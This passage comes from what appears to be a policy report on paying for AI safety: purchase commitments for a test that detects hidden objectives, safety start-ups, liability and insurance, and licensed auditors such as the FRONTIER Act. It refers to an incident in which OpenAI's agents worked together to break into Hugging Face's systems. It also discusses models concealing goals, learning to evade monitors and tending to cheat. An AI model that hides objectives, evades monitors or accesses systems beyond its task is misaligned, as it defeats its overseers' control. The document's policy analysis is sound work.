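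GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later promised more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives, but it is disputed how many of those lives were saved because of the commitment.

The commitment probably did little for research. Development Today's *MSF on Gavi's revisionist history* reports that Gavi's chief executive credited the commitment with helping to bring about the GSK and Pfizer vaccines, and that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called this untrue. MSF has the better case, since both vaccines were in late clinical trials when the donors made their pledge. Gavi's own final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on vaccines already in development. The commitment did encourage manufacturers to put several doses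 in one vial, which lowered costs.

The evidence that the commitment sped up supply is better. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccines with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence, and the reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* recommend checking how robust the estimates are. But Gavi's evaluation, which used three other vaccines for comparison, also concluded that the scheme had probably raised coverage, although demand might have been high without it.

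MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which still built too little capacity. Shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020, at $2.00 a dose. MSF argues that with better information on costs, the donors could have set a lower price from the start.

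Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one company would probably have accepted less. They defend the higher price because so many people would have died if the companies had refused a lower one. If the donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for $1,638, then offering $2.00 instead of $3.50 made sense only if the risk of refusal was below 1.5%. The argument is weaker if the money could do more good elsewhere. If a healthy year cost just $150 elsewhere, a 25% risk would have been acceptable.

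For AI safety, this is better evidence about adoption than about invention. The closest equivalent would be a tool that already works but developers are slow to use, such as stronger isolation for AI agents. The evidence is weaker for products that nobody has invented yet. In 2020, the US government ordered COVID-19 vaccines before any had approval, and the first was ready that December. But demand was enormous anyway, and the companies built on decades of publicly funded research. Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* describes a more speculative case, a $925 million commitment by a group called Frontier to buy carbon removal. A commenter on that post mentions a group considering something similar for AI safety.

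### A purchase commitment for a safety tool

A useful product would be a test that finds hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues but conceals from its developer. Schmidt Sciences already pays for such research in advance. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes grants of $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. A group of funders could instead promise $60 million for a test that works, paying the inventor $2 million for each of the first 30 audits of advanced models. The developer of each model would add $100,000.

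The funders would have to write down what "works" means. Suppose a test catches 90% of models that have a hidden objective and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If only 1% of models have a hidden objective, just 15% of the flagged models will have one, and developers will soon ignore the alarms. If the test wrongly flags only 0.5% of models without a hidden objective, the figure rises to 65%. Proving such a low rate with 95% confidence requires testing about 600 models without hidden objectives and getting no false alarms.

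The funders would also need models that they know have hidden objectives. Researchers can deliberately train a concealed goal into a model, which is then called a "model organism", after the animals biologists use to study disease. But goals that arise by accident may look different inside the model, so a test could detect every planted goal and still miss accidental ones. A vaccine's maker can run trials on people who face the actual disease, whereas nobody has a collection of advanced models with confirmed, naturally occurring hidden goals. The funders would therefore have to pay for better model organisms first, probably with grants.

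Inventors must not see the models used in the final trial, or they will build a test that recognises those particular models. Competitions for AI capabilities already keep their test cases secret. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to be scored on private visual puzzles, and the best solved 24%. With so many teams, one could win by luck even if the test cases are secret. If 1,000 teams guessed at random whether each of 20 models had a hidden objective, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one team got 17 or more right. Funders should therefore limit the number of attempts and retest the winner on new models.

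A computer can score yes-or-no answers, but a developer also needs to know what the hidden objective is. If inventors describe it in their own words, judges must decide whether each description is close enough, as in the Alignment Research Center's contest. With $60 million at stake, the losers will challenge those decisions. The funders could instead require each test to pick the right objective from a list of 50, so that guessing succeeds only 2% of the time. Judging would then be fair, but the task would be easier than in real use, where nobody has such a list.

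Inventors can meet a specification without solving the problem. Training a goal into a model leaves traces, and a test might detect the recent training instead of the goal. The builders of the trial should therefore give the harmless models a similar amount of extra training for innocent purposes. After the sale, developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may teach it to hide its objective better. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says that many current tests are easy to "train to" in this way. The contract could forbid using the test during training and make later payments depend on new trials with each generation of models.

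Companies would lobby over all these details. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with a product close to market push for specifications that fit their own approach and exclude their rivals'. They suggest letting several groups design commitments and compete for the money. They also think a payment by the user is a useful check when the product is still far off, because it shows whether anyone wants it. That check would work less well for a safety test than for a vaccine. A developer may refuse to pay $100,000 for an excellent test if it bears little of the harm from a misaligned model or fears that a bad result will delay a launch. A public institute might therefore be a better customer.

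### Companies that sell safety

Start-ups already sell safety without any such promise. Businesses that use AI pay for reliability, because an assistant that invents facts or ignores instructions costs them money. They also pay for security against attackers, who may hide instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read. As agents do more of the work, their owners want to monitor them. AI developers also buy specialised tests of their models.

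Investors have put substantial sums into such companies. Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for developers, announced $80 million in funding that September. In the same month, the network company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, which sells protection for AI applications, for $180 million. Each of these sums is larger than the Alignment Project's entire first round.

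Customers have little reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall on others. Suppose a bank's AI agents could cause a $10 billion disaster, and a monitor lowers the yearly chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The public gains $10 million a year in expectation. But if the bank can lose at most $100 million before it goes bankrupt, the same reduction is worth only $100,000 a year to the bank, so it will buy a cheaper monitor that catches everyday mistakes.

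The developers' own research shows which topics commercial motives tend to leave out. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined the relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and IAPS counts 61 papers in its summary. They also considered what each company stood to gain from each kind of research, and identified three areas that may progress slowly without outside support:

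- model organisms of misalignment,
- multi-agent safety, which concerns how groups of AI systems behave together, and
- safety by design, which tries to build systems that are safe because of how they work.

Companies have different reasons to neglect each of these areas. A company that builds a convincing model organism may give regulators an argument for stricter rules. Safety by design could require a company to give up the approach its business is built on. Multi-agent failures can involve several companies' systems, so no single company gets the full benefit of preventing them. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, suggests that this gap in research was serious.

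The mapping is more than two years old and leaves out the companies' unpublished work. It also counts papers without measuring their quality. Since then, grants have reached all three areas. The Alignment Project supports LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system designed to be safe, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Schmidt Sciences has funded a project on model organisms. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a 2026 call for research on multi-agent safety, with grants of up to $1 million from funders including Google DeepMind. A developer may be willing to share the cost of research that it would not have paid for alone.

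Supporters of safety companies argue that these companies can grow far faster than nonprofits. Investors supply more money than most philanthropists and accept the risk that a company fails. Paying customers show whether a tool works outside the laboratory, and a tool built into a product reaches users without a separate campaign to persuade them. Safety companies could help most with adoption, which was the main weakness in the Hugging Face incident. They might also produce the tools and staff that regulators or private auditors will need later.

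Critics worry that these companies speed up progress in capabilities. A better understanding of a model's inner workings can help its developer train a stronger one. Supporters reply that so many people already work on capabilities that a few start-ups make almost no difference. Their argument is plausible for research but less so for deployment. A monitor that catches agents' everyday mistakes can lead businesses to use agents much more, which increases the risk to the public if the monitor misses rarer and more serious failures.

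Commercial needs can also change what a safety company works on. A company that starts by studying hidden objectives in models may find that its customers want fewer wrong answers, and its investors will expect it to follow the customers. Supporters hope that methods built for today's models will improve step by step as models do. That only works if failures are visible, and customers may not notice when a capable model has learned to avoid a monitor. Buyers who lack the expertise to judge a safety product may also choose the most reassuring one.

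A funder can correct some of this by paying a company for the work its customers do not want. For example, the AI Safety Fund gave the British company Faculty AI a grant to automate the search for biological risks in models. In the bank's case, a funder could pay the extra cost of the better monitor, as long as that cost is below the $10 million it is worth to the public. The funder could also require the company to publish its methods, which investors might otherwise want to keep secret.

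## Liability and compulsory insurance

People harmed by an AI system can sue the company responsible, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the harm. This does not require a funder to pay for safety measures, such as the monitor that the bank in the last example would not buy. The developer with the $100 million safety programme, for example, would have gone ahead with it if it had no rivals and bore at least 20% of the harm.

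The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability automatically gives AI companies a stronger incentive to take precautions as the risk grows, and leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know the cheapest ones. Companies and their customers can divide liability among themselves by contract, but they cannot do this with third parties, who had no chance to negotiate.

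### Negligence and strict liability

People harmed by an AI system can seek compensation for injuries and damage under tort law. In most cases they must prove negligence, which means the developer failed to take reasonable care. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, courts usually treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a law meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred can be enough to prove it.

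Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous however carefully people do them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and he thinks that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

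The choice between negligence and strict liability affects which safety work a developer has reason to do. If the attack on Hugging Face had caused serious damage, a court could have found OpenAI negligent for isolating its agents poorly, because isolation is a known precaution. It could hardly have faulted the company for failing to invent a training method that removes the tendency to cheat. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage even if it had taken every known precaution, so it would have had a financial reason to look for such a method, or to run fewer risky tests until it had one.

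Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes a smaller change. If a model does something that closely resembles a deliberate crime, courts would let a jury hear the case even if the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. An agent that breaks into another company's computers would seem to qualify.

Several bills would make it easier to sue over harm from AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models in its model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would also give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue, and would void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI systems as defective products, according to the Senate Judiciary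 Committee's summary.

The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, would introduce civil penalties for developers that break its safety rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the legal text. Unlike damages, a civil penalty punishes a breach of the rules whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the money normally goes to the government. Its effect depends on its size, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, caps penalties at $1 million, a trivial sum for a large developer, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Jacobs describes the federal proposal as a minimum that states may exceed, so a state could presumably still adopt strict liability.

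### The limit set by a company's assets

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm. Cutting the chance of this by one percentage point saves society $10 billion in expectation. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so the same cut saves the developer at most $200 million. If the precaution costs $300 million, the developer will not take it, although society would gain about 33 times the cost. Strict liability and larger damages awards do not help, because a bankrupt company cannot pay.

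The leading developers are now much bigger than this. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public. The share price would probably collapse after a disaster, so victims might collect far less than that. But the owners would still lose their money, and the prospect of that loss deters them. The asset limit is therefore most serious for smaller developers and for disasters that cause well over $1 trillion in damage, and after human extinction nobody could sue at all.

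### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases, which are added to compensation for the victim's actual losses.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion releases a system with a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can mostly ignore it because it could not pay more than $20 billion of the damages. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. If the smaller accident happens, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages, which the developer could pay. The expected charge from those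 punitive damages is $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

A developer could then owe much more for a near miss like the Hugging Face attack than for the harm done by taking the limited data its agents took. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If the chance in the example were actually 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, acknowledges that current US law greatly restricts punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the ordinary damages.

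Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. If the developer cut the chance of the smaller accident from 10% to 1% and left the larger risk alone, its expected charge would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. The public would face the same risk of disaster and would lose the warning a smaller accident provides. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this problem and replies that punitive damages should be highest for the accidents whose prevention would do most to prevent a catastrophe. The principle is right, but applying it requires an understanding of how AI systems fail that researchers don't yet have.

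### How a premium could pay for safety work

Compulsory insurance would ensure that someone can pay at least part of a large claim. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk in which Weil combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of losing all of it. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Staff and other costs add $2 million. The insurer must also keep the $1 billion available, and if investors want an extra 3% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds $30 million. The premium is then $42 million a year.

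Suppose a $3 million test would reveal a flaw and halve the risk. The insurer's expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so it would gain by paying for the test. It could also charge lower premiums to developers that pass. If premiums don't reflect how careful each developer is, insurance makes the problem worse, because the developer no longer pays for its own accidents.

An insurer with several clients may pay for work that none of them would fund alone. A post by the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance, where a homeowner has little reason to consider that a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Similarly, if $30 million of research would save five AI developers $10 million each, no single developer would fund it, but an insurer covering all five would save $50 million.

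However, an insurer has no financial stake in damage beyond its policy limit. If a developer worth $20 billion had to buy $30 billion of cover, the money at stake would rise from 2% to 5% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. That would be an improvement, but most of the externality would remain.

Calculating the premium is harder when there is no loss history. Suppose five developers have operated for four years without a disaster. Each developer's yearly chance of a disaster could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of no disaster in all 20 company-years. At 14%, the expected loss on the $1 billion policy would be $140 million instead of $10 million. This calculation also assumes that next year's models are as dangerous as past ones. An insurer can base the premium on a bad case, offer very little cover or refuse to sell any.

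### Whether insurers reduce risk

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses history to make an optimistic case for insurance. In 1896, fire insurers founded the body that writes many US fire codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash ratings have influenced car design for decades. These examples show that insurers can set and enforce standards, but not how many fires or crashes the insurers prevented.

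Daniel Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham earlier reviewed the wider record and were sceptical of insurers as regulators. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply the same doubts to AI. They compare AI insurance with cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data theft, and conclude that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk.

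Cyber insurers usually assess a company with a long questionnaire that misses important details, such as how the company has set up its encryption. They base most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security seldom pays less. An insurer that inspected companies more thoroughly might lose customers to a rival. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. They also have trouble learning from their own claims, because the lawyers they send to manage an incident sometimes keep details of the failed safeguards out of the record in case someone sues.

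CSIS gives cyber insurers more credit, saying their requirements determined companies' actual security practices. Both accounts can be true, since an insurer can impose a standard without knowing whether it works. CSIS itself says the market matured without a good way to verify customers' safeguards.

The comparison with cyber insurance is less discouraging for frontier developers than for AI users generally. A cyber insurer has thousands of small clients and cannot send experts to each one. An insurer with a handful of developers each paying $42 million a year could afford months of testing. But it would still not know which safeguards prevent a catastrophe, and Schwarcz and Wolff are most pessimistic about such rare, poorly understood losses. They expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to count.

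### What insurers cover and exclude

Most insurers have responded to AI by preparing to exclude it from coverage. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". Claims can be large even without a catastrophe. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for $110 million over false search results.

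More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Most existing business policies still cover AI by default because insurers wrote them before these systems were common, but that could change as companies renew their policies.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. CFC added it to seven types of policy in June 2026, Beazley asks customers how they manage their AI systems, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Munich Re's policy is closest to what supporters of insurance hope for, because an expert examines the system and then risks money on it. But these products cover only up to $25–50 million per customer.

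Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover, which would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. If a law required $10 billion of private insurance now, developers might find nobody willing to sell it, in which case the requirement would work as a ban.

### Putting insurers' own money at stake

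*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law & AI) argues for compulsory insurance as an alternative to private auditors. A developer would usually choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it stands to lose its own capital if it approves a dangerous system.

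Insurers have their own money at stake, which is an advantage, though a weaker one than it seems. Schwarcz and Wolff's essay, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes cyber insurers that also had money at stake but kept inspections light to avoid losing customers. Compulsory insurance stops developers from going without cover, but they can still choose the least demanding insurer. To prevent that, a regulator would have to set minimum inspection standards, or all developers would have to share one insurer.

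US nuclear law offers a model for a common pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator pays a share of the rest, up to a fixed limit. The two layers now provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. CSIS recommends preparing a similar system for AI, with government support for losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

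Pooling liability gives AI companies a reason to monitor each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies pay part of the damage from a rival's catastrophe. If five companies worth $20 billion each shared a $1 trillion loss, the one at fault would still lose at most $20 billion, but the other four would together have $80 billion at stake in its behaviour. They might share alignment methods or insure one another, as competing large US law firms do. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose an insurer jointly owned by the frontier developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared research.

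Pools also have drawbacks. Careful companies would pay for losses caused by careless ones, and members that all want to move fast could agree on weak standards. A liability cap like the one for nuclear power would also remove the incentive to prevent losses above the cap. If taxpayers covered those losses for free, they would subsidise the riskiest developers.

Trout (2024) tries to avoid this subsidy by having the government charge for its support. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how much computing power the run used and how efficiently, and the scheme would fund safety research. The added expense might slow down large training runs. But a careful and a careless developer with equally large runs would pay the same unless experts also adjusted the fee for each company's safeguards.

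AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, through which investors rather than insurers would supply some of the money. Investors deposit money and receive regular payments from a developer. If a specified disaster occurs, their deposit pays for the damage. The bonds could raise more capital than insurers are willing to risk, but investors would have the same trouble as insurers in pricing the risk with so little data.

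### Liability alone, and proposals to limit it

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main form of AI regulation because it deals directly with the externality. Weil is replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until the government has proper safety rules. Liability does deal directly with harms a company can pay for, but for larger harms it depends on punitive damages and insurance that barely exist yet.

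Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants both liability and regulation. Amodei would keep existing tort law and hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. This negligence standard demands less of Anthropic than strict liability would. Amodei argues that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, but that lawsuits alone cannot ensure safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives do not align. The race models support this conclusion, since their teams take large risks to win even though they bear the full losses from a disaster.

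Liability can even discourage some safety work. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating or disclosing new risks because their findings could help someone sue them. For example, a company that tests for hidden objectives and finds one has created evidence against itself. Compulsory reporting could counter some of this secrecy. Schwarcz and Wolff favour it because insurers and governments need data to measure the risks, and cyber insurers failed for two decades to collect enough by themselves.

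Supporters of liability shields would instead give developers legal protection in exchange for openness. A developer working with poorly understood technology cannot easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable, and fear of a ruinous award may keep useful products off the market. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a federal bill that offers developers a liability shield if they disclose how they trained and specified their models.

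The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion.

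Such a shield would apply where developers already have too little reason to be careful. A developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages if it injured 99 people but nothing if it injured 100. Publishing a protocol may help outsiders notice problems, but it is a poor substitute for following a good one. A shield that required developers to meet demanding standards would be easier to justify. California's SB 813 would have offered one to developers that met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed in the legislature.

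## Licensed private auditors

Under some proposals, the government decides how safe AI systems must be and licenses private organisations to inspect them. These inspections are compulsory and separate from lawsuits.

### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), while both had positions at OpenAI. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. They argue that public agencies are too slow and underfunded to keep up with AI, while self-regulation lets companies with a conflict of interest decide how safe is safe enough. In a regulatory market, private regulators compete to sell oversight to the companies a government wants to regulate.

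Clark and Hadfield's example is commercial drones. A drone that uses AI to interpret what its camera sees is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the input to fool the model. A pattern painted on a roof, for instance, might make the drone mistake the roof for its landing pad. A regulatory market for this risk could work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as no more than one successful attack per 100,000 flights.
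2. It licenses private regulators whose methods look likely to achieve that outcome. One might test drones against a library of known attacks, while another pays hackers to find new ones.
3. Every drone company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.
4. The regulator sets detailed rules for its clients and inspects them.
5. The government compares the clients' results with the target and revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

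The last step works for drones because the government can count attacks. If a regulator's clients make 10 million flights a year, the target allows 100 successful attacks, and 200 would be clear evidence of poor oversight.

AI catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge auditors by counting how many their clients have. Suppose a good auditor keeps each client's yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, while a bad one lets it reach 5%, and each auditor has two clients. After ten years, there is a 36% chance that the bad auditor's clients have had no catastrophe and an 18% chance that the good auditor's clients have had at least one. The government would therefore have to judge auditors by their methods, or by how often their clients have smaller failures, such as AI agents breaking into systems outside their task.

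### Why competition might produce better tests

Clark and Hadfield think that controlling AI is about as hard a design problem as building it, and that markets already direct far more money to building it than to controlling it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Requiring companies to buy oversight would give investors a reason to fund better ways of providing it.

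If thorough oversight cost each developer $20 million a year, six developers would spend $120 million a year, several times the Alignment Project's first round of grants. An auditor that invents an equally reliable test taking 200 hours of expert work instead of 1,000 can charge less and finish sooner. Developers would pay well for the saved time, since a delayed launch can cost them far more than the audit. Better tests would also reduce the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance a developer accepts to make a system safer.

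But an auditor can also finish sooner by looking less carefully, and a developer in a hurry may like that just as much. Competition improves the tests only if somebody other than the client checks whether they work. With drones, the attack figures provide most of that check. With frontier AI, the licensing authority would have to do the checking, and it would need enough expertise to tell a fast test from a superficial one.

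Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, makes the more modest argument that competing verifiers can keep improving their testing methods, whereas a law that prescribes one method soon goes out of date. This is a convincing reason to keep test procedures out of statutes, but a government agency could also update its methods without a new law.

### The FRONTIER Act

US lawmakers call these private auditors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The main federal proposal for them is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. An official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it demands more from larger ones:

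| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO of whether its safeguards are adequate |

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will require. A company that promises little can pass the yearly audit easily. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the promises are good enough, and it also assesses models that a company uses only internally.

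Under the bill's standard for "adequate", a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would seem to pass, because its expected harm is $100 billion. Nobody can estimate the expected benefits or the expected harm well, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the same model. The drone target leaves much less room for disagreement.

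To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will get problems fixed and how it will keep its methods current. The official must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if it misled the government about its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix.

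Developers would have to give an IVO timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. They could impose security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on its work. Wijk and colleagues had much less freedom when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

The IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven more to judge whether that response was enough. The public would get a redacted version of the report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could order the developer to suspend the model.

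The FRONTIER Act leaves most rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their own staff for ties to the industry. For the yearly audit, the bill itself forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the findings. Developers would still hire their own auditors and IVOs.

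A very large developer that failed to hire an IVO, denied it access or failed to file a report could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million over a year. However, the bill contains no penalty for ignoring an IVO's recommendations. The government could force a change only once a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close the gaps an IVO finds earlier than that.

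This serious weakness makes an IVO much less powerful than a private regulator that sets rules for its clients. Lawsuits might partly make up for it, because a developer that caused a disaster after ignoring a licensed expert's written warning would struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care.

The IVO itself would have almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could win only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would risk auditing a frontier developer. But unlike an insurer, an IVO would mainly risk its licence and reputation.

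The bill's required assessments might also take about 18 months to begin after it became law, or longer if licensing was slow. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so it could not extend the rules to developers below the threshold if more efficient training made dangerous models possible with less computing power.

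### What the revised bill changed

The biggest reported change concerns state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, made the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive.

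*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. Of the other two serious federal proposals, the MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside companies. Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-leader in July, has not formally joined the revised version.

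Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Technology companies would prefer a single national standard. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the head of the trade group CCIA argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This objection is weak if state rules on IVOs apply only to companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. It would be a more serious problem if several states sent different auditors to examine the same model, because few experts can do this work.

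### State schemes and the White House deadline

California's failed SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have made certification voluntary and rewarded it with a liability shield. Such a shield gives companies a reason to hire auditors, but if an auditor approves a dangerous system, people injured by that system may lose compensation. Connecticut has since chosen to pilot independent verification, and Virginia to study it. A pilot could show how long audits take and what access auditors need, but it would show less about dishonest or careless developers if they can decline to take part.

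California may go further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the state's governor that would put every major AI company under ongoing oversight by independent evaluators. They have no legal force unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them.

The nearest deadline is 31 December 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and on 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the deadline to monitor model safety. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which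 is what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

That deadline has not yet passed, so it is not known whether the companies will meet it. A company could do so just by signing a contract with an auditor, before any auditing takes place, and the auditor needs no licence. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

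Relying on companies' goodwill is risky when oversight is becoming harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. The institute wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers.

### When companies choose and pay their auditors

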